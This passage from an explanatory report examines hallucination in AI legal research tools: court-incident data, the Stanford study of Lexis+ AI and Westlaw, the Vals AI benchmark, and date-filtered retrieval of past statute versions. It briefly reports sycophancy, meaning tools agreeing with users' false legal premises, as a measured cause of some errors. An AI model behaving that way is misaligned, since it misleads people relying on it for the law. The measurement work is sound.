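False holdings are also common in the database. Demir counts 933 of 2,203 matters (42 percent) in which someone cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support. The categories overlap, since one filing can contain both an invented case and a misdescribed one. The true share is probably higher, because a judge or opponent notices a missing case at once but may never read a real one closely enough to see that it was misdescribed.

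Search may make false holdings a larger share of chatbots' legal errors. In their questions on scientific research, Fan and colleagues counted wrong references and unsupported content separately. With search, GPT-5.2's rate of wrong references fell from 28.1 to 6.4 percent, but its rate of unsupported content was still 51.6 percent, down from 73.8. If legal answers follow the same pattern, users will see fewer cases that don't exist, but a larger share of the remaining errors will get past someone who only checks that the case is real.

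### Why court incidents are not error rates

The database can't be used to calculate an error rate because it has neither a count of errors nor a count of attempts. Nobody knows how many filings contain AI text. The ratio of the 1,492 American entries to the twenty million civil cases that reach state courts each year, about 1 in 13,000, is nearly meaningless as an error rate. The entries span several years and include federal cases, and many of the twenty million cases involve no AI and no legal citations.

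The database undercounts errors because it includes an incident only if somebody notices it and a judge then writes about it. It misses the false cases that lawyers find and delete when they check AI drafts. More careful checking would therefore lower the count even if the models stayed the same, and a surge of new users would raise it even if the models improved. Entries also vary in the number of errors they cover. One from April 2026 records nine invented cases, while others record only one.

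The database also can't show which chatbot is the most reliable. Most entries from spring 2026 list the AI tool only as "implied" because the decision doesn't identify one. Comparisons between countries are unreliable too. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage is strongest for the United States because court information is easier to get there.

Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". That may well be right about court filings, where an opponent and a judge both have reason to check, but we can infer little from that about answers that never reach a court. If a chatbot cites an invented case when it tells the employee in Portland that the secret recording is lawful, and nobody ever finds the recorder, the mistake will not appear in any database.

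## Legal research tools that look up their sources

On a law school exam in administrative law, OpenAI's o3 model applied the *Chevron* test, which the Supreme Court had already overruled. The model's knowledge ended in May 2024, a month before the ruling, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review that first appeared on a law librarians' blog. A model that searched a current database before answering could have found the ruling. It would also be less likely to invent cases, because it would have real ones to work from. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, and the large legal publishers have sold research tools that use it since 2023.

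### From the question to the citation

Suppose the employee in Portland asks such a tool, "Can I record my boss without telling him?" The tool turns the question into a query, searches a database, selects passages, has a model write an answer from them, and attaches citations.

Anything missing from the question is also missing from the search query. The question here doesn't name the state or say whether the conversation takes place by phone, and the answer depends on both. Many questions also need legal analysis before anyone can search for the answer. In *Hallucination-Free?*, the main study of these tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked whether a court should grant an airline's request to dismiss a lawsuit over deaths in a plane crash. The question was about negligence, but one tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. Follow-up questions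 are also hard to search for, because "What about on the phone?" means little by itself. In a 2025 test of legal conversations mentioned by LLRX, retrieval systems found at best 33 percent of the relevant documents.

The search then ranks documents by how well they match the query. Older systems match keywords. Many newer ones use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. If q is the embedding of the query and d that of a passage, a common measure of the match is

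similarity = (q · d) ÷ (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Cosine similarity reaches its maximum of 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The formula has no term for the date, the court or whether the law is still in force. The Ninth Circuit's 2023 opinion against Oregon's recording law and its 2025 opinion upholding that law discuss the same statute in similar words, so a search about the statute would probably rank both near the top. Developers can filter the results by date or court, but then the tool has to work out which date and court matter.

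A search can also return a case when no relevant one exists. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a LexisNexis product, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure order by a different judge. They suspect that the order matched because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the word "judge" appears nine times in its roughly 900 words.

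Opinions are long, so a tool may pass only excerpts to the model, and an excerpt can leave out the sentence that shows where a rule applies or who is speaking. Without its heading, a paragraph from Judge Lee's dissent in the Oregon case would read like a statement of the law. When asked about a deadline under the bankruptcy rules, Lexis+ AI described a case about deadlines in tax court. Magesh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the excerpt lacked the crucial information or the model failed to use it, because the tools list the documents they retrieve but not the exact text the model receives.

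The model draws on its training as well as the retrieved passages when it writes an answer. If the training text contains far more about a general rule than about the exception in a passage, the model may follow the general rule. It may also misread a clear passage. For example, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research credited a court with recognizing players' intellectual property in things they had created in the online game *Second Life*, but the cited passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game.

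The last step attaches citations, and it can attribute a correct description to the wrong court. Westlaw's tool accurately summarized a ruling by three Ninth Circuit judges but attributed it to the larger panel that later overruled them. If a tool made the same mistake in the Oregon case, it would present the 2023 ruling as the outcome of the 2025 rehearing, and the employee would conclude that secret recording was lawful.

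### Testing three commercial tools

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Neither company had published evidence for these claims. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested both products, along with GPT-4 without search and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only guides written by the company's own lawyers. The versions they tested are now old, but no other study has examined the errors of commercial legal tools in such detail.

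The researchers preregistered 202 questions, putting the list on record before the test so that they could not choose questions they already knew the tools would fail. Eighty were general research questions, including 20 from bar exam practice. Another 70 depended on the place or time, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Twenty-two contained a false premise, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels. The remaining 30 asked for simple facts, such as the author of an opinion.

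People with legal expertise graded every answer for correctness and groundedness. An answer is correct if it is relevant and contains nothing false, even if it covers only part of the question. It is grounded if its key claims cite legal documents that support them and apply to the question. For example, the answer that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct, and citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* makes it grounded. Citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, would make it misgrounded, because that case doesn't support the claim. Without a citation, the answer would be ungrounded.

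The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as accurate if it was correct and grounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete. In computer science, "grounded" usually means only that an answer matches the documents the model received, so a faithful summary of a repealed statute would pass. Magesh and colleagues also required the source to be governing law, so an answer based on stale law failed whether the error came from the search or the model.

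The table gives results calculated from the published counts. The fourth column leaves out incomplete answers. The last column covers 11 questions whose correct answer had recently changed because of an appeals court ruling.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | Hallucinated on recent changes in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 3 of 11 |
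| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 6 of 11 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% | 3 of 11 |
| GPT-4, no search | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% | 9 of 11 |

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's low hallucination rate only because it so often failed to give a usable answer. When it did give a complete answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-4. Complete answers from Westlaw's tool were wrong nearly as often, so only Lexis+ AI's complete answers were much more reliable than GPT-4's.

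Retrieval seems to have helped with recent changes in the law, although 11 questions are too few to rank the tools. Lexis+ AI did especially well on a related question, which was based on the premise that a six-year deadline might apply to certain claims by employees who lose their jobs for reporting fraud. Congress had amended the statute after the Supreme Court found it ambiguous, and Lexis+ AI corrected the premise and cited the updated section.

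On some other questions, Westlaw's tool did worse than GPT-4. It hallucinated on 9 of 20 questions about well-known rules, such as the four factors of fair use, while GPT-4 hallucinated on one. On 30 questions drawn from Supreme Court cases, Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 14 and GPT-4 on 7. GPT-4 may have memorized much of this material, since both sets of questions came from a public benchmark. But Westlaw's tool appears to have been built on GPT-4, so searching, or how the tool used the results, probably made some answers worse.

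Longer answers are part of the reason. Excluding refusals, Westlaw's averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave Westlaw's more room for a false statement. If every word carried the same independent risk of error, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its hallucination rate to

1 − (1 − 0.17)^(350 ÷ 219) ≈ 26 percent

On that rough assumption, length accounts for about half of the gap between the two tools.

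### How far the percentages can be trusted

With only 202 questions, chance leaves a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way on Lexis+ AI's 17 percent hallucination rate and 6 or 7 on Westlaw's 33 percent. Grading adds uncertainty too. When a fourth person independently graded 48 of the answers, they chose the same category as the original graders for 85 percent of them. The gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is too large for these two sources of error to explain, but they could explain a difference of a few points.

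Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the advertising suggested. They state that their figures don't estimate the error rate on lawyers' everyday questions. Only the companies know what those questions are. But the tools also failed on ordinary material, with Lexis+ AI hallucinating on 6 of the 20 bar exam questions and Westlaw's tool on 7.

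Graders counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a single false statement, even one with no bearing on the question. An answer that left out something important still counted as accurate if everything in it was true. A lawyer might therefore find some of the "hallucinated" answers useful and some of the "accurate" ones dangerously incomplete.

The comparison with GPT-4 is the least reliable part of the study. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to cite cases and "not hedge unless absolutely necessary", so that its answers would resemble those of the legal tools. This instruction encourages guessing and probably helps explain why GPT-4 gave so few incomplete answers and so many wrong ones. If GPT-4 had been free to decline, it might have hallucinated less than 43 percent of the time, so the 26-point gap between GPT-4 and Lexis+ AI can't be attributed to retrieval alone.

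### Camping in Missouri and a car search in California

Missouri's House Bill 1606 made it a misdemeanor to sleep or camp on state-owned land without authorization. The Missouri Supreme Court struck the bill down in *Byrd v. State* (2023). Lexis+ AI's answer nevertheless described such camping as a class C misdemeanor and cited *Byrd*.

The search had found a highly relevant source, the case that ruled on the bill. But a court has to describe a law before ruling on it, so the opinion contains a clear account of the offense as well as the holding that the law is invalid. Magesh and colleagues trace the tool's answer to the opinion's statement of facts and its analysis. The tool reported what the bill had said but left out the holding.

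This answer would have led someone planning to sleep on state land to believe that a law made it a crime, when that law was no longer in force. Another rule might still have forbidden it, but the answer didn't cite one. Even looking up *Byrd* in a citator wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the decision could still be good law.

The California example concerns a driver who can't produce identification. *Arturo D.* had allowed police to search, without a warrant, places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet, but the California Supreme Court overruled it in *People v. Lopez*. Lexis+ AI presented the *Arturo D.* rule as current law and cited *Lopez* in support.

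Here, too, the tool found the relevant decision, just as a query about the *Chevron* test can find *Loper Bright*. An officer who relied on the answer would think the decision permitted a search when it had in fact withdrawn that permission.

Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake about abortion in a trial run that isn't part of the results. It gave the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. The case it cited, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, had not been overturned and even carried a positive symbol from Shepard's, but it described the overruled *Casey* decision. A tool could catch such errors by checking every precedent its answer relies on, as well as the ones it cites. To catch the Missouri error, it would also have to check the statute's status.

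### Overruled cases that may have lost their citations

In many answers, Westlaw's tool stated a proposition from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. One question was about the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court hearing a claim for an equitable remedy, such as an injunction, also decide related legal claims. The tool stated the rule with a proper citation, then added an exception without one. The exception's wording appeared only in a search result below the answer, a 2003 Missouri appeals decision. The Missouri Supreme Court rejected that view in 2004.

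Magesh and colleagues suspect that the design of the tool produced this pattern. On their account, it would work as follows:

1. The search retrieves a case that a later court has overruled.
2. The model uses the case to write a sentence.
3. In a second pass, the software looks for citations to attach to the answer.
4. It leaves out any case that has a red flag in Westlaw's KeyCite but keeps the sentence.

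A filter like this would presumably be meant to keep lawyers from citing bad law, but it would remove citations from the statements most likely to be false, where a citation could have alerted lawyers to the problem. In the graded answers, the researchers never saw the tool cite a red-flagged case, although some answers discussed such cases without citing them. That fits their theory but doesn't prove it, since Thomson Reuters has published few details of the design and a model can also omit a citation by accident.

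Removing red-flagged cases before the model writes would prevent the problem, but the tool would also lose any rulings in them that are still good law. Keeping the cases and showing the flag next to any sentence that cites one would let the reader decide whether to rely on it.

### Why the answers were wrong

The researchers compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had retrieved to identify one or more likely causes. "Naive retrieval" means the search missed the best sources. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept with a similar name. "Inapplicable authority" means the tool used a source from the wrong place, court or statute, or one that a later decision had overruled. A reasoning error is a misreading or faulty inference,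 and sycophancy is agreement with a user's mistaken assumption.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The percentages are shares of each tool's hallucinated answers, and they add up to more than 100 because an answer can have several causes. Combined with the overall hallucination rates, they imply that inapplicable authority contributed to hallucinations in 6 to 8 percent of each tool's answers. This is the closest the study comes to measuring how often the tools used law from the wrong place or time, but the figure also includes cases about the wrong statute.

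Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents but misinterpreted them. It cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral on a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money, but the Supreme Court held the opposite in that case. A stronger model would probably have helped Westlaw's tool more, while a better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI more.

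A research tool can give stale law because its search returns outdated sources or because it misreads current ones. Ask Practical Law AI also gave the undue burden standard as current, citing three articles that all discussed the end of *Casey*. One had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. Reading those articles correctly would have prevented the mistake, but it wouldn't have been enough if the search had returned only an old opinion applying *Casey*.

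Sycophancy caused few errors, which is encouraging for people without legal training. GPT-4 and the two main research tools often corrected false premises in users' questions. Ask Practical Law AI also rarely agreed with false premises, but mostly because it refused to answer.

### The vendors' replies

Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the Stanford study covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. The company granted access after that version came out. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024) reported the revised results, in which AI-Assisted Research had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools.

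LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that both companies disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower rate and offered to work with Stanford on benchmarks. The article also quotes a blog's complaint that the companies cited unpublished internal data. Without the questions and grading rules, outsiders can't tell whether the internal tests contradict the study or used easier questions.

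The disagreement is partly about what "hallucination" means. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. LexisNexis explained that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". If that means only that every link leads to a real document, the Missouri answer was consistent with the promise. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also meet that standard. LexisNexis released a second-generation version of its tool after the tests, and the results don't cover it.

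Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the research team's summary of its own study, argues that a misgrounded answer, which cites a source that doesn't support it, may be even more harmful than an invented case because users may trust it too much.

### ChatGPT with search, legal products and lawyers

By 2025, general chatbots could search the web, so legal tools were no longer the only ones that could look up sources. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a report from a company that evaluates AI systems, compared ChatGPT with the legal products Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms contributed 200 research questions with model answers. A group of lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing where it came from.

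Vals AI based half of the overall score on accuracy, 40 percent on the quality of the sources and 10 percent on presentation. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT and the average legal product both scored 80 percent. On source quality, the legal products averaged 6 points more than ChatGPT. ChatGPT's sources were better only on questions that required the latest information, which Vals AI attributes to ChatGPT's access to the open web.

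Graders gave each answer up to three points, and the accuracy score is the average share of points earned, so a score of 80 percent doesn't mean that 80 percent of the answers were right. LLRX's review of the research infers that about one in five answers contained errors, but the average would be the same if three in five answers each lost a single point. These scores therefore can't be compared with the 17 and 33 percent from 2024 to measure progress.

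The scoring was also lenient toward stale law. An answer that cited amended or superseded law could still earn two of the three points for sources, lowering its overall score by only about 13 points out of 100. It would lose more if the old law made the answer itself wrong, which matters much more than the citation score to someone who wants to know whether an act is lawful.

A question about how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance shows how quickly such a test can go out of date. The reference answer, written as of March 2025, named Colorado, Maryland and New York, but added that Colorado's program would end on July 1. Vals AI collected the answers in the first three weeks of July, when only two of the three laws were still in effect. ChatGPT correctly identified those two, although it cited only an article. None of the legal products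 mentioned Colorado or the repeal, and the lawyers scored 55 percent.

All of the products found another recent change, the 2024 amendment to a federal rule on commodities trading, when asked for the rule's new thresholds. But the question named the rule and mentioned that it had been updated, which indicated what to look for. Most of the other questions also included a hint about where to search, such as "Search California primary law", which made the right jurisdiction much easier to find. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's did not drop.

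The report gives no results for the companies in the 2024 study. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If companies with poor results are more likely to withdraw, the published scores overstate how well legal AI performs overall. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

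### A randomized trial with law students

Lawyers don't usually hand in a tool's answer unchanged, so its error rate is only part of what matters. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested how people perform with the tools by giving 127 law students six realistic assignments, such as drafting a legal memo and analyzing a complaint. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan Law School's magazine, each student did two assignments without AI, two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval, and two with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model without retrieval. The study randomized which tool went with which assignment. Both AI systems date from 2024.

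The students' work contained 3 hallucinations when they used Vincent AI and 11 when they used o1-preview, according to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). The rate with Vincent AI was about the same as without AI. If every student finished every assignment, there were 254 assignments with each tool, so hallucinations were rare in both groups. The difference between the tools is suggestive but not conclusive, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 6 percent of the time if both were equally prone to error.

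These low numbers are compatible with the 2024 study, because the students could notice and remove a tool's errors, and some assignments involved little research. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the two systems used different models and Vincent AI also supplied ready-made prompts.

Vincent AI hallucinated less, but o1-preview improved the work more. Both systems raised its quality on four of the six assignments, by roughly 10 to 28 percent with o1-preview and 8 to 15 percent with Vincent AI. Using o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest combining retrieval with a reasoning model, which could reduce both the search failures and the misreadings that Magesh and colleagues found.

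### The products of 2026

Newer tools have since replaced those in the 2024 study. LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel Legal that August. A year later, Thomson Reuters replaced CoCounsel Legal in the United States with what it calls "a complete rebuild" (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The advertising has also become more cautious. Thomson Reuters' *Beyond chatbots* says the product's sources reduce the risk of hallucination, whereas the company once wrote that it avoided hallucinations.

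In *United States v. Farris*, decided on April 3, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit criticized a lawyer for a brief he had prepared with CoCounsel, one of these newer products, apparently after August 2025. The brief cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The lawyer had left the checking to his staff. The case shows that a tool connected to Westlaw's database could still be involved in fabrication, but one brief is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

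Thomson Reuters now has its own benchmark, CoCoBench. Alexander (2026), who is responsible for CoCounsel's reliability at the company, argues in *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* that bar exam questions and single prompts are poor measures of legal work. This is a fair criticism of both the 2024 study and the Vals AI report, since neither allowed follow-up questions. In August, *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) described an evaluation in which experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel Legal's performance on 50 complex tasks.

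Realistic tasks and expert graders are improvements, but the company still chose the tasks for its own product. Magesh and colleagues warn that company-led audits of facial recognition and hiring software lacked independence and missed serious problems. But independent testing is laborious. According to Stanford HAI, the law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half on one legal AI product without developing "hard metrics", because checking the answers took so much work.

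Repeating the 2024 study on current products would be easier than designing a new one. Magesh and colleagues withheld a random half of their questions from publication so that developers couldn't train models on them. Anyone who used those questions today would first have to check the answers against current law.

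## Looking up the law in force on a given date

The standard rate of French corporate income tax was 33⅓ percent in 2018. It fell every year until 2022, when it reached today's 25 percent. Article 219 of the tax code set all five rates, so a tool that searches for the article to answer a question about 2018 can easily return the version in force today.

### Why ordinary search returns the wrong version

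Successive versions of an article of law often differ by a single rate or threshold, as Cymbler, Guez and Fabre explain in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026; RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation). Their embeddings are therefore closer to one another than to those of other texts, and a similarity score can't separate them. Many legal tools avoid the problem by storing only the current text, but then they can't retrieve, for example, the rate that applied in 2018. The researchers collected 21,040 versions of 3,696 articles of the French code, including 94 versions of the article on tax-exempt income.

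Some search systems also rank documents higher just because they are newer. Prior and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hanpei Fang and colleagues changed passages only by adding invented publication dates. Language models that re-ordered the search results moved passages with newer dates up. In the case of the German driver whose blood a doctor took on a police officer's orders in March 2017, that preference would favor the later rule, which didn't apply.

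### Filtering by date

Date-limited retrieval removes the other versions before the model writes anything:

1. Extract the date of the act, d, from the question.
2. Identify the statute that the question is about.
3. Look up when each version of each provision started and stopped being valid, and keep a version only if start ≤ d < end.
4. Search the remaining texts for the relevant provisions.
5. Give those provisions to the model in full and have it answer from them.

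In the driver's case, d is March 3, 2017. The version of Section 81a that required a judge's order was valid until August 24, 2017, so the rule keeps it and excludes the version that took effect that day. For the tenant who emailed his landlord on February 20, 2025, the rule keeps the new text and excludes the old one.

Prior and colleagues built two systems of this kind. In both, a simple pattern-matching program finds the date and the language model names the statute. One system then retrieves the six passages most similar to the question and supplies the full sections they come from. The other shows the model the statute's table of contents and has it choose sections. Neither system relies on the model to choose the version of the statute, which models often got wrong on old-law cases in the Chinese tests.

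### The German benchmark

The two systems competed against the same models without search and with web search, on 312 questions about six German statutes, from the Civil Code to the Income Tax Act. There are three categories:

- **Recent amendments (115 questions).** The law changed after November 1, 2024, and the new version governs, as in the tenant's case.
- **Earlier law (113 questions).** An older version governs, as in the driver's case.
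- **Earlier law in several sections (84 questions).** The answer combines several sections, at least one of them in an older version.

In one question from the last category, an auditor negligently approves false accounts on March 10, 2020, which costs the company €1.2 million. The company can recover only €1 million, because the law then capped liability at that amount. The cap for such companies has since risen to €1.5 million, so a model that applies the current text would incorrectly calculate the recoverable amount as €1.2 million.

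GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were chosen for the questions on recent amendments because their training text predates those changes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 answered the questions in the other two categories. The first number in each cell is the percentage of answers with the right outcome, and the second is the percentage that earned full marks for applying the right version of the law.

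| Questions and model | No search | Web search | Date filter, similarity search | Date filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent amendments, GPT-5.1 | 40 / 14 | 47 / 17 | 83 / 75 | 83 / 73 |
| Recent amendments, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 / 5 | 63 / 56 | 87 / 70 | 83 / 71 |
| Earlier law, GPT-5.2 | 50 / 35 | 47 / 45 | 73 / 56 | 73 / 48 |
| Earlier law, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 / 15 | 64 / 63 | 79 / 73 | 81 / 68 |
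| Earlier law, DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 / 12 | 40 / 15 | 50 / 48 | 44 / 47 |
| Several sections, GPT-5.2 | 43 / 18 | 39 / 31 | 57 / 40 | 62 / 50 |
| Several sections, Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 / 10 | 64 / 58 | 74 / 52 | 79 / 67 |
| Several sections, DeepSeek v3.2 | 27 / 10 | 30 / 11 | 39 / 30 | 45 / 32 |

Both date-limited systems produced more correct outcomes than either alternative for every model and category. The gain was largest for recent amendments, whose text the models could not have learned in training. On these questions, GPT-5.1 without search got 40 percent of outcomes right, which is no better than guessing because many of them have a yes-or-no answer. None of its answers earned full marks for reasoning, compared with 46 to 50 percent when its search was limited by date. The two date-limited systems did not differ significantly on recent amendments.

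The filter removes the wrong versions but doesn't guarantee that the model will use the right one. A model can still name the wrong statute, miss a section or answer from memory. When GPT-5.2 chose from the table of contents, it declined to answer 15 of the 113 questions on earlier law, perhaps because the supplied sections didn't settle them. Without search, it declined only one. Even with the filter, only 7 to 37 percent of answers to questions about several sections earned full marks for reasoning, which means that many right outcomes came with flawed arguments.

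The scores without search may be too low. Under the prompt, models had to answer only from the legal texts provided and give a fixed refusal if these were insufficient, but models without search received no texts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused to answer 22 of its 115 questions in that setting.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote all the questions and reference answers from the statutes. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed 697 of them and accepted 312. They rejected the rest for reasons such as legal errors in the answer or an answer that was the same under both versions of the law. The accepted questions are probably sound, but they are easier to date than a real user's account. The German examples state when the decisive event happened, while a tenant might write only that he objected "a while ago".

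Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded the answers. To check its grades, a legal expert independently graded 192 answers to 48 of the questions. Agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was highest for outcomes, at 0.86, and lowest for citing the right provisions, at 0.55. Grading errors could hardly produce the gains of 43 to 63 points on recent amendments, but they could matter for DeepSeek's 7-point gain on earlier law with the table of contents.

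### What web search did for new law and old

Web search raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's correct outcomes on recent amendments from 24 to 63 percent. GPT-5.1 gained only 7 points and rarely applied the new version of the law. On earlier law, Claude Opus 4.5 improved sharply, while GPT-5.2 reached slightly fewer correct outcomes than without search. DeepSeek's results hardly changed, but it had no search tool of its own and received short excerpts that a separate program had found.

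Prior and colleagues also split the questions on earlier law at October 30, 2014, the midpoint of the period the questions cover. With web search, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on questions with more recent facts. The researchers attribute this gap to search engines favoring fresh content. No other setting showed a significant difference.

Older texts may also be harder to find online. Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025) explain in *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* that Germany has no official archive of past versions. The government's website shows only current law, and the private archive that supplied the benchmark's texts has snapshots only from 2006 onward. Even the current text can be out of date. An act that took effect on May 14, 2024 was still missing from the official version of the statute it amended on July 30, 2025.

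*Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) provides more evidence that web search is a poor substitute for a dated collection of statutes. Its legal search agent was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for good answers, and could search both the web and such a collection. A version limited to the web ended training with an average reward of 0.469, compared with 0.561 for the full agent. The gap was widest on tasks that required the exact wording of a statute.

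### How much the filter itself contributes

The German scores reflect both the benefit of having the statute's text and the benefit of having the right version of it. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for some questions, accuracy fell substantially, but they don't report by how much.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured the effect of the date filter alone in their Thai benchmark. They gave 13 models the same search tool twice, first over current law and then over the law in force on the date of the court's decision. The dated search raised scores by 0.11 points out of ten on questions about amended sections and by 0.47 on questions about repealed ones, recovering roughly half of what the models lose by reading the current text. It found only 48 percent of the sections the court had relied on, up from 40 percent with current law. Weaker models that rarely used the search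 tool gained nothing.

Cymbler and colleagues report far better results for French tax law. Eleven models answered 209 questions about past rates and thresholds, averaging 3.0 percent from memory, 2.7 percent with the current text and 98.3 percent with date-limited retrieval. The two low scores largely reflect how the questions were chosen. The researchers dropped every question that any model had answered from memory in a preliminary test, and kept only one question whose answer appears in the current text. The 98.3 percent is more informative because it shows that choosing a version by its dates works almost perfectly once the search has found the right article. But each question asks for a single number at a stated date, and 84 percent of them name the article. A model doesn't have to work out which rule applies or apply it to facts, as it does in the German and Thai tests.

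### When one date is not enough

Prior, Hof and colleagues point out that if a criminal law changes between an offense and the sentencing, a German court has to compare both versions and apply the milder one. A filter with a single date discards one of the versions the court needs.

A system may also have to look up different sources as of different dates. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) gives the example of a doctor accused of negligence. A court has to judge the treatment by what was medically known when it was given, and a system that used the newest studies would fault the doctor for not following findings that did not exist yet.

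Courts sometimes apply the wrong version of a law. In October 2019, a German appeals court banned evening and Sunday afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium because of noise limits. According to Prior, Hof and colleagues, the court relied on limits that a revised regulation had replaced in September 2017. The stadium's building permit dated from November 2018, so the revised limits, which allowed five more decibels, should have applied. To select the right version, a system must identify the permit as the decisive event, which the date filter can't do.

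Transitional rules can override the dates. A legislature may apply a new rule to disputes already under way or keep the old one for existing contracts. These instructions often appear in the amending act rather than the amended section, so a database of sections can miss them. Some amendments also take effect before they are published. Prior, Hof and colleagues found 5 among 148 issues of Germany's law gazette and excluded them because the daily copies of the law they used as a reference don't show backdated changes. A complete record of such an amendment needs both the date from which the rule applies and the date when people could first have known of it.

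The Thai benchmark uses the date of the court's decision, which may be years after the events. Some of its decisions rest on statutes that the legislature had already repealed by the decision date. In those cases, filtering by that date would remove the text that the court applied.

Cymbler and colleagues list other kinds of questions that a system can get wrong, including comparisons of the law before and after a reform, requests for the version "prior to law X", and questions about versions that have passed but aren't yet in force. They didn't test any of these, so the 98.3 percent figure doesn't cover them.

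Even the right text may be hard to verify. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that a database can store a rule's period of validity without recording which act or ruling began or ended it. A lawyer needs that information to check the dates. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) argues that legal search should treat a provision's dates, its place in the statute and the origin of its wording as explicit constraints instead of relying on similarity.

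### Keeping the record of versions correct

Someone has to produce the versions of the law that the filter selects from. Legislatures usually publish amendments as instructions, such as "replace '3,000' with '5,000'", and applying them to the old text is called consolidation. Mistakes can carry over from one amendment to the next. If the first amendment inserts a sentence about damage above €10,000 and the second changes that sentence, a system that fails to insert the sentence cannot apply the second amendment.

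Prior, Hof and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, apply 908 amendments to four German codes. Its text matched the official version exactly in 50 percent of cases, with 76 percent for the Criminal Code and 30 percent for the Income Tax Act. Across 117 chains of successive amendments, averaging 2.79 amendments each, the share fell to 21 percent. Compounding errors would produce roughly this result, since a 50 percent chance of success at each step would leave about 15 percent of such chains correct.

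Standard similarity scores stayed high despite these failures. The single amendments scored about 0.98 out of 1 on a measure of similarity in meaning, and the chains 0.97. Changing "may" to "must" hardly affects such a score but can reverse a person's rights. A legal expert reviewed 100 of the texts that didn't match. In 36, the error materially changed the section, and in 12 it made a major change or affected people's rights. If those shares hold for all the mismatches, about a quarter of single amendments produced a text with a materially different rule. Most of the errors would have been easy to fix once noticed.

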